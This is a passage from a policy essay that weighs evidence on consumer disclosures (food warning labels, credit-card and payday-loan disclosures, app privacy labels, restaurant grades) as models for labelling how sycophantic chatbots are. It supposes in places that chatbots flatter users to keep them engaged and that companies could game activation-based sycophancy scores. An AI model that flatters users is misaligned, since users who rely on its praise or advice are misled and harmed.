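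A limit also has to separate products that people choose between, which Chile's did not do for chocolate. Chilean legislators considered separate limits for different types of food but decided that shoppers would find them confusing. A chatbot regulator would likewise have to decide whether coding assistants and companion chatbots should share one limit.

The best limit also depends on how companies will respond. In a version of the cereal model that considers only sugar, a limit of 16.5 g helps shoppers most if recipes stay the same. If companies can change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 g, not far from Chile's final limit of 10 g. Chile could base its limits on the nutrient content of unprocessed foods, but a chatbot regulator has no comparable benchmark for flattery.

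Finally, the law measures what officials are worried about. When a cereal's sugar content falls from 25 g to 22.4 g, everyone who eats the same amount of it eats less sugar, and a laboratory can confirm the change. An activation score is only a proxy for flattery, and companies could game it as some manufacturers have gamed official tests. The regulator might then see many chatbots score just under the limit and be unable to tell from the scores alone whether any of them had become less sycophantic.

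## Credit card, loan and adviser disclosures

Chile introduced its warning labels together with advertising and school bans, so it is hard to tell how much each achieved. The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, or CARD Act, allows a cleaner comparison. It limited the fees banks could charge and required them to print a new disclosure on monthly statements.

### A fee limit and a disclosure in one law

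The fee limits took effect in February and August 2010. Banks could no longer charge customers for going over their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to those fees in advance. They also generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if the customer had paid late in the previous six months.

From February 2010, statements also had to show how long minimum payments alone would take to repay the balance, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. Someone who owed $3,000 at the average interest rate and paid $60 a month would need almost seven years to clear the debt. The new box would show them that a little over $100 a month would clear it in three years.

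In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied both measures using monthly records from 2008 to 2011 on about 160 million accounts at eight banks. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover. Fees on the two had moved in parallel before the law.

After the law, annual fees on consumer cards fell by 1.6% of the amount borrowed, relative to business cards. Nationwide, this comes to $11.9 billion a year. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved the most, about $58 per account each year. Over-limit fees almost disappeared, mainly because banks stopped charging for these transactions, not because they refused them. Customers did not pay late more often when the penalty shrank.

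The 36-month box achieved far less. The share of account holders who paid roughly the suggested amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this saved at most $57 million a year, assuming that all of these people would otherwise have paid nothing. That is less than a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved. The box had at least as much potential to save people money, since the average account paid $168 a year in interest and $58 in fees.

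Critics had warned that banks would make up for the lost fees by raising interest rates. The researchers found no sign of this, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the money. Even if banks had recovered that much on every account, customers would still have kept about $4.6 billion a year, about 80 times the most the box could have saved. The data end in 2011, so the researchers could not tell whether banks invented new fees later.

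A better design might have made the box slightly more effective. Many customers who banked online saw it only if they opened a PDF of their statement. It was also irrelevant to the half of consumer accounts already on course to clear their balance within about 15 months, because the suggested payment was lower than what their holders were already paying. The researchers could not tell whether the people who switched to the suggested amount had previously paid less or more, so the box may have led some to pay less. Similarly, someone whose chatbot flatters them less than the reference score on its label might see no harm in switching to a more flattering one.

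The rule on over-limit fees changed the default so that customers who did nothing paid no fee, but it still allowed the fees. It produced more than half of the savings for customers with low credit scores. A regulator could take a similar approach to sycophancy by requiring companion chatbots to be frank by default and letting users choose a more flattering setting.

### Seven letters to Mexican cardholders

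*Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) tested messages that were much harder to miss than a box on a crowded statement. The sample was 167,190 credit cards from the riskiest third of a large Mexican bank's clients. In February 2011 the bank sent each of 77,175 randomly chosen cardholders from this sample one of seven messages. Each message came alone in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement, with the important figures in roughly 50-point type.

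A letter showing cardholders their own interest rate changed their average debt by 35 pesos, or 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had no effect on late payments or account closures either. The cardholders paid an average of 44% interest a year, and only 3% of those surveyed claimed to know their exact rate, so most seemed to have something to learn from the letter.

Chilean shoppers bought less cereal when a label gave them new information, but Mexican cardholders did not borrow less after the letter, possibly because many of them had nowhere else to move their debt. Cardholders who also had a card at another bank did reduce their debt in response to the letter, by 525 pesos, or about 3%, in the first month.

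Another letter showed how many months it would take to clear the debt with only minimum payments. The average was 27 months, while cardholders in a later survey guessed 13. The letter did not reduce debt. Among people who regularly paid interest, it raised the share behind on their payments by 1.1 percentage points two months later. Seira and colleagues suggest that some people gave up when they learned how long repayment would take. The increase in late payments is a tentative finding because it comes from one of many subgroups and the effect across all recipients was not statistically significant.

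Comparing people with their peers worked somewhat better. One letter used a picture of a thermometer to show clients that their risk of default was high compared with similar people's. It cut the share of clients behind on their payments by 1.5 percentage points, or about 8%. The letters cost 2.5 pesos each and easily paid for themselves.

The bank also added its own letter congratulating clients whose risk was low compared with similar people's. The share of these clients behind on their payments then rose by about 7%. They all came from the riskiest third of the bank's customers, so the favorable comparison may have reassured people who still had reason to worry. Similarly, a user who reads "less sycophantic than most" on a chatbot's label may stop double-checking its advice.

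Even the letters that worked had no detectable effect after two months. In a follow-up at two other banks, groups of about 30,000 customers received a table of competing banks' interest rates, either once or every month for seven months. Neither version had a statistically significant effect on debt or late payments. A live display on a chatbot would repeat its message far more often, but these results give little reason to expect repetition alone to make a difference.

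### The payday message that worked

Payday lenders in the United States give people cash until their next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. On a two-week loan, this is equivalent to an annual interest rate of around 400%. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether better information would lead people to borrow less. In 2008, 77 stores in 11 states took part for two weeks each, handing out the cash in specially printed envelopes. The researchers randomly chose which envelope each store would use each day. Some days it was the lender's usual envelope, and on others it carried one of these messages:

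- Annual rates. The typical rate on a payday loan was 443%, compared with 16% on a credit card, 18% on a car loan and 10% on a subprime mortgage.
- Dollar costs. The fees on a $300 payday loan came to $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months. On a credit card, the same debt would cost $2.50 and $15.
- Repayment times. A simple graphic showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

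The lender then provided records for the 1,441 customers who had agreed to take part, about a fifth of those asked. The dollar message made customers 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in each pay period over roughly the next four months. Customers who got the usual envelope borrowed in 54% of pay periods, so this was a fall of about 11%. The other two messages seemed to reduce borrowing too, but in the main analysis their effects were not statistically significant. The differences between the three messages were not significant either, so the dollar message may not have been the most effective.

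If it was, the likely reason is that it corrected a specific mistake. In a phone survey of 185 of these customers, the researchers asked what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months. Most who answered gave the fee for a single pay period. Many also gave an annual interest rate of about 15%, apparently confusing it with the $15 fee. The dollar message showed the fees already added up, alongside the cost of a more familiar kind of loan.

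Borrowers could also act on the message by taking a smaller loan next time, or none. The Mexican cardholders had a harder task because they owed about 18,000 pesos on average and earned around 9,000 a month. Learning that repayment would take 27 months did not make the debt any easier to repay. But this is only a plausible reading of two very different experiments. Bertrand and Morse point out that each of their messages combined several psychological ideas, so they cannot say which ideas mattered.

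Customers who described themselves as self-controlled responded more strongly to the dollar message. This fits the evidence from Chile that labels help people who lack information more than people who lack self-control.

An activation score is more like an annual interest rate than a cost in dollars. Few users would know what a sycophancy score of 0.7 meant for them. "Praised a bad business plan in six out of ten tests" would mean much more to them, but a regulator could not get that figure from an activation score alone and would have to test what the chatbot says.

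Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), an otherwise enthusiastic blog post about the payday experiment, warns that the experiment held the lender's behavior constant. Lenders forced to print such a message might find ways to weaken its effect. Texas tested this when it required payday lenders in 2012 to give customers a disclosure inspired by the experiment. Austin and Dallas also restricted the loans themselves, limiting their size relative to the borrower's income and requiring borrowers to pay them down gradually.

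Wang and Burke (2022), in *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas*, estimate that the city rules cut loan volume by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas once the cities began enforcing them. In an earlier version, they estimated that the statewide disclosure cut loan volume by 13% in its first six months and found that prices did not change.

The disclosure therefore worked about as well under a real mandate as in the experiment, unlike the food labels, which did better in the laboratory than in practice. But as with the CARD Act, direct limits had several times the effect of disclosure.

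Whether regulators should go beyond disclosure depends on why people borrow. Someone who needs cash to repair the car they drive to work may be worse off without the loan. Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether disclosure is enough, but they argue that an 11% reduction in borrowing is worth having from a cheap measure that leaves people free to borrow in an emergency. The same argument favors labeling a chatbot's behavior over limiting it if some users benefit from a very affirming companion.

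### A true figure that led people to costlier loans

Disclosures can do harm. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed requiring mortgage brokers, who arrange loans from lenders, to disclose what the lenders paid them. Lenders paid brokers more for loans with higher interest rates, and the department worried that brokers were putting borrowers into such loans without their knowledge and keeping the extra money. Banks that lent directly to borrowers would not have to disclose their equivalent earnings.

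Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the idea at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They showed just over 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. Three groups saw different versions of the disclosure on one of the loans, and two groups saw no disclosure. Each person also compared two loans that cost the same.

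| Response | No disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Chose the costlier loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Recognized that two loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |

In each pair, the loan with the disclosure was either cheaper than the other or cost the same. When the two cost the same, most people who chose between them picked the loan without the disclosure. They seem to have taken the broker's pay as a sign that the loan was expensive, even though they could see what both loans cost. Moving the disclosure to a second page did not solve the problem.

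The researchers used simplified forms, which made the disclosure easier to notice than it would be among real mortgage papers, so their results apply to people who notice and read it. Making this disclosure more prominent would probably have done more harm.

In 2007 the same two economists tested redesigned mortgage forms, and the FTC reported that better disclosures could significantly help people recognize what a loan would cost. The useful disclosures showed the borrower's costs, unlike the harmful one, which showed the seller's earnings.

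Like disclosure of the broker's pay, an activation score describes something hidden that may influence what users get, but it doesn't measure what they get. If it distracts people from the quality of a chatbot's answers, they could end up with worse advice.

The experiment also shows the danger of making only some sellers disclose. If a law required sycophancy labels on companion chatbots but not on general-purpose assistants that people also use for company, users might avoid a labeled chatbot and choose an unlabeled assistant that flatters them as much or more.

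### Advisers who disclose their conflicts

An adviser has a conflict of interest if bad advice would benefit the adviser, as when a doctor earns money from a treatment the patient may not need. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. A chatbot company has a similar conflict if flattery keeps users talking and the company earns more as a result.

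Experiments suggest that disclosure can make biased advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people do not discount biased advice enough even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and that advisers may exaggerate more once they have disclosed it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel it is justified because the client has been warned, which is called moral licensing, and they may also exaggerate strategically to make up for the discounting they expect.

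Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and an adviser profits if the buyer overestimates its value. Without disclosure, the adviser might suggest $320,000, and the buyer might believe it. With disclosure, the adviser might suggest $350,000, and the buyer might subtract $20,000 for bias. The buyer would then believe the house is worth $330,000, so disclosure would have increased the error from $20,000 to $30,000.

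Later experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it. A patient whose doctor has mentioned a financial interest in a treatment may worry that refusing it would look like an accusation.

Not all experiments find that disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm in some experiments, but they argue that these experiments are often unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is reasonable, though Cain is defending a conclusion he helped to establish. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest it may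 be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Some of these problems are more likely than others with chatbots. A chatbot label would probably put little pressure on most users to follow the chatbot's advice, since they can ignore it without offending anyone, though people who are attached to a companion chatbot may feel more. Moral licensing might make a company's staff feel freer to make a chatbot flattering once users have been warned, but this is speculation.

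The most serious problem is that people discount biased advice too little. Suppose a chatbot labeled "high in sycophancy" calls someone's business plan excellent. The user can't tell whether an unbiased adviser would call it good or hopeless. They may not discount the praise at all, since the MIT display made people trust their chatbots more.

### Regulators lose faith in disclosure

In October 2019 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets published a joint report, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default*. The two regulators drew on a decade of case studies from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and found that mandatory disclosures and warnings had often been ineffective and had sometimes harmed consumers. Karen Chester, ASIC's deputy chair, said in an ASIC statement that it was time to stop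 treating disclosure as the default consumer protection.

The regulators argued that simpler disclosures do not make a complicated product simple, and that some companies complicate their products on purpose. They also stressed that the same disclosure can affect people differently. According to Money Management's *ASIC*, an article in the Australian trade press, ASIC wanted companies to share the responsibility that disclosure had placed on consumers. It also planned to make more use of its powers to intervene directly in sales of financial products.

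A collection of case studies is weaker evidence than a systematic review, and regulators have an interest in arguing for using their own powers. But the CARD Act and the Texas payday rules support the regulators' main point, because in both cases a direct limit achieved much more than a disclosure introduced at about the same time.

Britain has gone further in making companies responsible for results. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required financial companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They still have to disclose information, but they also have to check that customers can understand it and to monitor how those customers fare.

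A similar duty for chatbots would require companies to find out whether flattery was harming their users and to fix any harm they found. Companies could use activation scores to look for the cause without showing the scores to users. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a good outcome for someone who comes to a chatbot for reassurance.

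## Privacy policies and app-store privacy labels

App-store privacy labels are the closest precedent for behavior labels on chatbots, because both describe something that software does out of the user's sight. Apple and Google adopted privacy labels after long privacy policies had failed to inform people. The labels were much shorter than the policies, but many were wrong.

### Ten minutes per policy

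In the late 1990s the FTC chose to rely on industry self-regulation to protect privacy online. Companies would publish privacy policies, people would pick the sites with the best protections, and competition would push other sites to improve theirs. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long this reading would take. The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. The average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

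The researchers put the plausible range at 181 to 304 hours a year. The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate because they had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly counts. But even a quarter of their 244-hour estimate would be 61 hours a year, and people who compared sites before choosing one would have to read more. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) put the burden at 76 days of full-time reading. His cost figure of $781 billion matches this study's, which suggests he was citing it. If so, 76 days is too high, because 244 hours is about 30 eight-hour days.

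Few people read privacy policies. For *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. A "quick join" button let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. All the students saw the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on that page, enough to read about 210 words at a normal speed. In the end, 93% agreed to the terms, and the researchers reported that 98% missed the planted clauses.

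Students signing up for an unknown network in a communications class may be less careful than people with more at stake. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nobody could enforce an outrageous clause. But the data sharing was much more realistic, and they had to notice it before they could object to it.

### Simpler notices

If length is the problem, shorter and clearer notices should help. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this with an online survey about risky sexual behavior, which most people have reason to keep private. They told respondents that the survey would support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six privacy notices, except for a control group, which saw a blank screen. The notices all described the same policy but differed in how closely they followed recommended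 practices for clear notices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type.

The clearest version of the privacy policy told respondents that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Yet simplifying the policy had little or no effect on how well people understood it, what rights they thought they had, or how much they revealed. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, adding that people who saw a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar told Congress that even a short warning box modeled on the Nutrition Facts panel made no difference.

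Ben-Shahar had already written a book arguing that disclosure fails, so readers might suspect him of designing a test to prove it. The two researchers tried to guard against this by circulating a draft of the paper to colleagues before collecting any data. A bigger limitation is that respondents saw only one survey, and a label might have more effect on someone choosing between two apps.

The evidence on comprehension is also mixed. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which the government commissioned to run six experiments on online terms, cites earlier research in which better presentation improved understanding. The Nutri-Score nutrition label helped French shoppers rank foods.

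Clearer wording may not help even careful readers much. The law school also describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit passages from Facebook's and Google's policies. The wording had no measurable effect on how people saw the policies. Many believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the passage was too vague to establish this. Strahilevitz thinks people rely on their experience of what companies do and assume it must be legal.

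### From the laboratory to the app stores

Cranor and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile been working on a "privacy nutrition label", a standard summary that people could read at a glance. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kelley, Cranor and others tested clear labels on phones and found that they could help people make better-informed privacy choices.

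Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed in April 2022 with the Data safety section of its Play Store. Both companies require app developers to provide the information. Apple's label sorts data into three groups: data used to track the user across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. An app can also carry the label "Data Not Collected". Developers fill in a form for Apple's label that covers 32 kinds of data and six purposes for collecting them. Google's label covers 38 kinds of data and separates data the app collects from data it shares with third parties.

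Developers fill in both labels themselves, and Apple states that it has not verified their answers. Food manufacturers also write their own nutrition labels, but officials can send the food to a laboratory, as Chile's law explicitly allows.

In her column in Communications of the ACM, Cranor complained that Apple's labels were hard to find, used confusing terms, and too often seemed to conflict with the apps' own privacy policies. She thought Google's had similar problems.

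### How often the labels were wrong

The most direct way to check a label is to run the app and record what it sends over the internet. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) built software that did this automatically on iPhones, spending about three minutes on each app. The software also inferred why an app was sending each piece of data, partly from which company received it. Of the 5,102 apps tested, 3,423 (67%) had labels that broke Apple's rules. Most of these labels left out data the app collected, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose for collecting data.

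When the researchers tested a sample of apps by hand, they found that 89% of the software's reports were correct but that it caught only 61% of the problems, so these apps probably had more bad labels than the software reported. The two-thirds figure is not the error rate for the whole App Store, because the researchers chose apps that seemed likely to collect sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies.

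A newer audit found far fewer errors. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, ran 2,441 labeled Android apps from Spain's Play Store for five minutes each. Only 7.7% sent data that their labels left out. They advise caution because they compared only a few kinds of data and did not check whether developers had stated the right purposes for the data. Labels may also have improved since 2022, or be more accurate on Android, but the two audits are too different to tell.

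Other audits compare labels with privacy policies, which is easier. But if the two disagree, the comparison shows only that at least one of them is probably wrong or incomplete, not which one. In 2023 Mozilla compared the two for 40 popular Android apps and found problems with about 80% of the labels, according to CPO Magazine. Only six apps earned an "OK" grade, and three had no label information, The Hacker News (2023) reported. Jen Caltrider, who led the project, said that the labels "give users a false sense of security". She gave the examples of Twitter and TikTok, whose labels stated that they did not share data with third parties.

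Larger studies also found many conflicts between labels and policies. In Moran and colleagues' audit, the two disagreed for 70.8% of the 2,047 apps that had both, usually because the policy mentioned data that the label did not. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the two for 6,051 Android apps and found at least one conflict in over 90% of them.

That last figure sounds worse than it is. The researchers made 28 comparisons for each app, using a language model to read the policies. If the model had misread 8% of the items, and its errors were independent, about 90% of apps would have shown at least one conflict even if every label had matched its policy. The other main result, that labels and policies disagreed on about a third of individual items, is more informative. The researchers suspect that some of this gap comes from a loophole, in which developers disclose sharing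 data with service providers in their policies but leave it off their labels.

### Why a short format did not fix accuracy

Shortening a disclosure makes it easier to read but no easier to fill in correctly. Many developers don't know what their apps collect. They build apps partly from other companies' code, which might show advertisements or record crashes, and they are responsible for declaring whatever data that code gathers. Some suppliers of this code publish guides to help developers fill in the label. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of these guides against the data the code sent, and 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide did not list location among the data to declare.

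Many chatbot companies would be in the same position. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on a rented model usually can't see the model's activations, so it would have to copy its activation scores from the supplier. Those scores might not apply to a chatbot with its own system prompt.

The categories also confused developers. Under Apple's rules, location counts as precise if its coordinates have three or more decimal places. An advertising analytics company stated in its guide that it collected only approximate location, but Xiao and colleagues saw it receive exact coordinates. They think the company may have misunderstood the term. Developers also have to separate their own advertising from third-party advertising, and both from "app functionality". According to *PrivPRISM* (2026), Google's abstract definitions cause similar trouble on Android.

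A definition can settle these fairly technical distinctions, but sycophancy is harder to define. If a regulator let each company choose the examples used to build its trait vector, two companies could both report a score of 0.3 and mean different things by it.

Some errors also benefit the developer. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps whose developers said they needed data for app functionality but used it for advertising, a purpose users like less. Several developers told Alsahdi and colleagues that a good privacy label was a valuable marketing tool. About 31% of apps in the App Store have the "Data Not Collected" label. An app developer can get a better label by ticking a different box, without changing the app, whereas a Chilean cereal maker had to take sugar out of its cereal to lose a warning.

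Labels can also go out of date. Alsahdi and colleagues tracked 926,240 apps and found that fewer than 6% changed their labels in four years. Some of the other apps' practices may not have changed either, so their labels weren't necessarily wrong. But when developers did change their labels, the new ones matched the apps' privacy policies little better than the old ones. In interviews and emails, developers said they had little insight into third-party code, and that larger companies split the work of labeling between legal, management and product teams. Only 128 of the 7,000 developers contacted gave usable replies, so the more careless ones may be underrepresented.

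A live display would solve this last problem, but the company would choose the trait vector and run the software, so the label would still be self-reported.

### What users made of the labels

People often struggle to understand the labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed iPhone users, who found the structure of Apple's labels confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar. Alsahdi and colleagues cite a later study in which Apple's and Google's labels left more than half of people's privacy questions unanswered. In *Beyond Privacy Labels*, Shiri, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed ten people Google's label for Snapchat along with four kinds of extra explanation. One participant, who liked the plain-language summary, had not understood anything on the original page.

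Labels can still influence people. *I would not install an app with this label* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that many items on Apple's labels made people see an app as riskier and feel less willing to install it. But this was a survey, and the food trials suggest the effect on real downloads would be smaller. In another study that Alsahdi and colleagues cite, labels on telehealth apps changed what people expected the apps to do with their data, often inaccurately. An inaccurate label does the most harm to people who pay attention to it, since they might choose an app because of a false "Data Not Collected".

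Ben-Shahar attributes the small effect of disclosure on privacy to people's preferences. He told Congress that most people are happy to trade their data for good services, and that some research finds they would pay no more than a few dollars to stop an app or website from collecting it. If he is right, better labels would change little because people have already made the choice they want.

But people who do value privacy have few ways to act on that preference. McDonald and Cranor point out that shoppers can compare the policies of several booksellers, but a site like Wikipedia has no direct substitute. The same is true of a messaging app that all of someone's friends use, or a city's official app for paying parking fines. In Moran and colleagues' audit, 49.5% of public-sector apps sent data that their privacy policies didn't disclose, compared with 15.1% of popular commercial apps.

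Switching apps in response to a privacy label may not help much either, because different apps often send data to the same companies. In the Spanish audit, 20 internet domains received 58% of the transmissions that contained personal data. Eight of those domains belonged to Google's parent company and received about 36%.

Chatbots may offer more choice in this respect. Two companion chatbots built on the same model can behave quite differently if their system prompts differ, so a user who wanted a franker one could probably find one, even if switching to it was hard.

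### Labels for journalists, researchers and enforcers

The best defense of privacy labels is that they can be useful even if ordinary users don't read them, because each label is a specific public claim by the developer that others can test. The Washington Post tested Apple's labels within about a month of their launch and found that many apps labeled as collecting no data did collect some, according to Digital Trends' *Apple’s new App Privacy labels are disconcertingly inaccurate when put to test*. Mozilla's review similarly drew attention to Google's labels.

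The standard format also lets researchers study a whole market. One team saved weekly copies of the labels of more than 1.6 million apps over two years. Another used Apple's labels to show that free apps tend to collect more sensitive data than paid ones, though this depends on developers having told the truth. Volunteers at ToS;DR ("Terms of Service; Didn't Read") also act as intermediaries by reading policies and grading each service. Some of the people Shiri and colleagues interviewed liked its color-coded warnings, but most were unfamiliar with it, and several doubted that its volunteers were reliable.

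Published claims also help enforcers. The FTC did not originally require American websites to have privacy policies, but it could accuse a company of deception for breaking one it had published. It also acted against Cartmanager, a company with no policy of its own that supplied shopping-cart software to online stores and secretly rented out their customer lists. The FTC argued that this was unfair because the stores had promised customers not to sell their data.

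Much of what journalists and researchers have learned from the labels so far is that they are unreliable. Knowing this helps users only if someone corrects the labels. Mozilla asked Google to state on each label that the developer had supplied the information, to review labels more regularly, and to publish quarterly reports on the action it took against developers who gave false answers.

Outsiders could catch these errors because they could test the apps without the developers' help. A researcher with a suitable phone can record an app's traffic and see whether it sends the user's location. The same researcher could not check an activation score without access to the model. They could test whether the chatbot flatters people, but a company accused of publishing a false score could reply that its score measures something else. A regulator would have to specify the trait vector and the test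 conversations, and make companies open their models to inspection, before outsiders could check an activation-based label. It could also have its own staff take the measurements, much as health inspectors do before a restaurant gets its grade.

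## Restaurant hygiene grades and car fuel ratings

Restaurant hygiene grades and car fuel ratings come from official tests, whereas app developers fill in their own privacy labels. An official test makes lying harder, but inspectors may apply it inconsistently, and a company with a better result may not have a better product.

### The Los Angeles grade cards

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, diners began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

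Restaurant hygiene grading became the most famous success in the study of disclosure. Fung and colleagues used it as their model of a good label, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated it as an exception to their case against mandates. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting grades elsewhere.

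Ho and colleagues believed the result until they planned a trial of grades in Seattle. They calculated that hospital admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and wondered why the fall had been so clear in Los Angeles. They then collected hospital records going back to 1983 and reports of salmonella cases back to 1964.

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. But one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before their data began. The main source seems to have been a single egg ranch, and northern counties largely escaped. As the outbreak faded, Los Angeles was likely to improve more than the rest of the state with or without grades. Neighboring Orange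 County, which did not grade restaurants, had a similar decline:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

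The original statistical model had a second problem. It used admissions for other digestive disorders as an extra comparison, but wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles these followed the same trend as foodborne admissions. After grades began, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9% in both. Comparing foodborne admissions in the two areas gives an effect of about zero. The original model averaged the two trends in the rest of Southern California into a single fall of about 5%, which made the grades appear to have cut foodborne admissions by about a quarter.

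Correcting the model shrinks the estimated effect of compulsory grades from about 27% to 18% when the comparison is still the rest of California. The effect disappears when the corrected model compares Los Angeles with its southern neighbors instead.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state, but acknowledge that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Their result could still be right if the Los Angeles grades also made food safer in neighboring counties. But Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of this, and it would imply that the grades had twice the effect in Orange County that they had in Los Angeles, which would be strange.

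In the reanalysis, the estimated effect of compulsory grades is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly a fifth fewer admissions to a fifth more, so grades may have prevented some illness. This leaves the most celebrated disclosure law without good evidence that it made anyone healthier. The original study wasn't strong evidence for a mandate either, because it found no significant difference between compulsory and voluntary posting. Campaigners still use the study's finding. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page urging local policymakers to consider grades, cites a 13.1% fall in Los Angeles hospitalizations.

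### Grade inflation and inconsistent inspectors

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores. But *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places and found that scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner.

In San Diego, 99.9% of the 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. At their last inspection, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and only two scored 89. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to pass, much as Chilean cereal makers cut sugar to just below the limit. But inspectors had discretion over which violations to record and how many points to deduct. One inspector told the Los Angeles Times in 1980 that giving a B for an 89 was "a judgment call".

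San Diego's underlying scores were more useful than its letter grades. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring that high at the next inspection, compared with 47% for one that scored lower, but diners who saw only the letter could not tell these restaurants apart.

In New York, by contrast, the grades introduced in July 2010 varied widely, but a restaurant's score was little help in predicting its next one. Earlier scores explained less than 2% of the variation in later scores, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. Mamoun's Falafel in Greenwich Village got 59 penalty points, in the C range, at its first regular inspection under the new system. It got 5 points and an A at the reinspection, then 16 points, in the B range, at the next regular inspection.

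Ho suspects that New York's scoring rules were too detailed. Inspectors could deduct points for 68 kinds of violation, compared with 48 in San Diego, and often chose from a wide range of points. A restaurant lost 6 points for 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area and 7 points for 31. San Diego had a single violation for all rodents and insects, worth 2 or 4 points. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two cities differ in other ways.

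New York's inspectors also seem to have been lenient near the cutoff, or restaurants may have learned to aim for it. Before grades, slightly more inspections ended with 14 points than with 13. Once 13 became the worst score that still earned an A, 3,923 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,416 with 14. Ho found no drop in food poisoning complaints to the city's phone line, though complaints are a crude measure of illness. Reinspections to settle grades also took inspectors away from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk.

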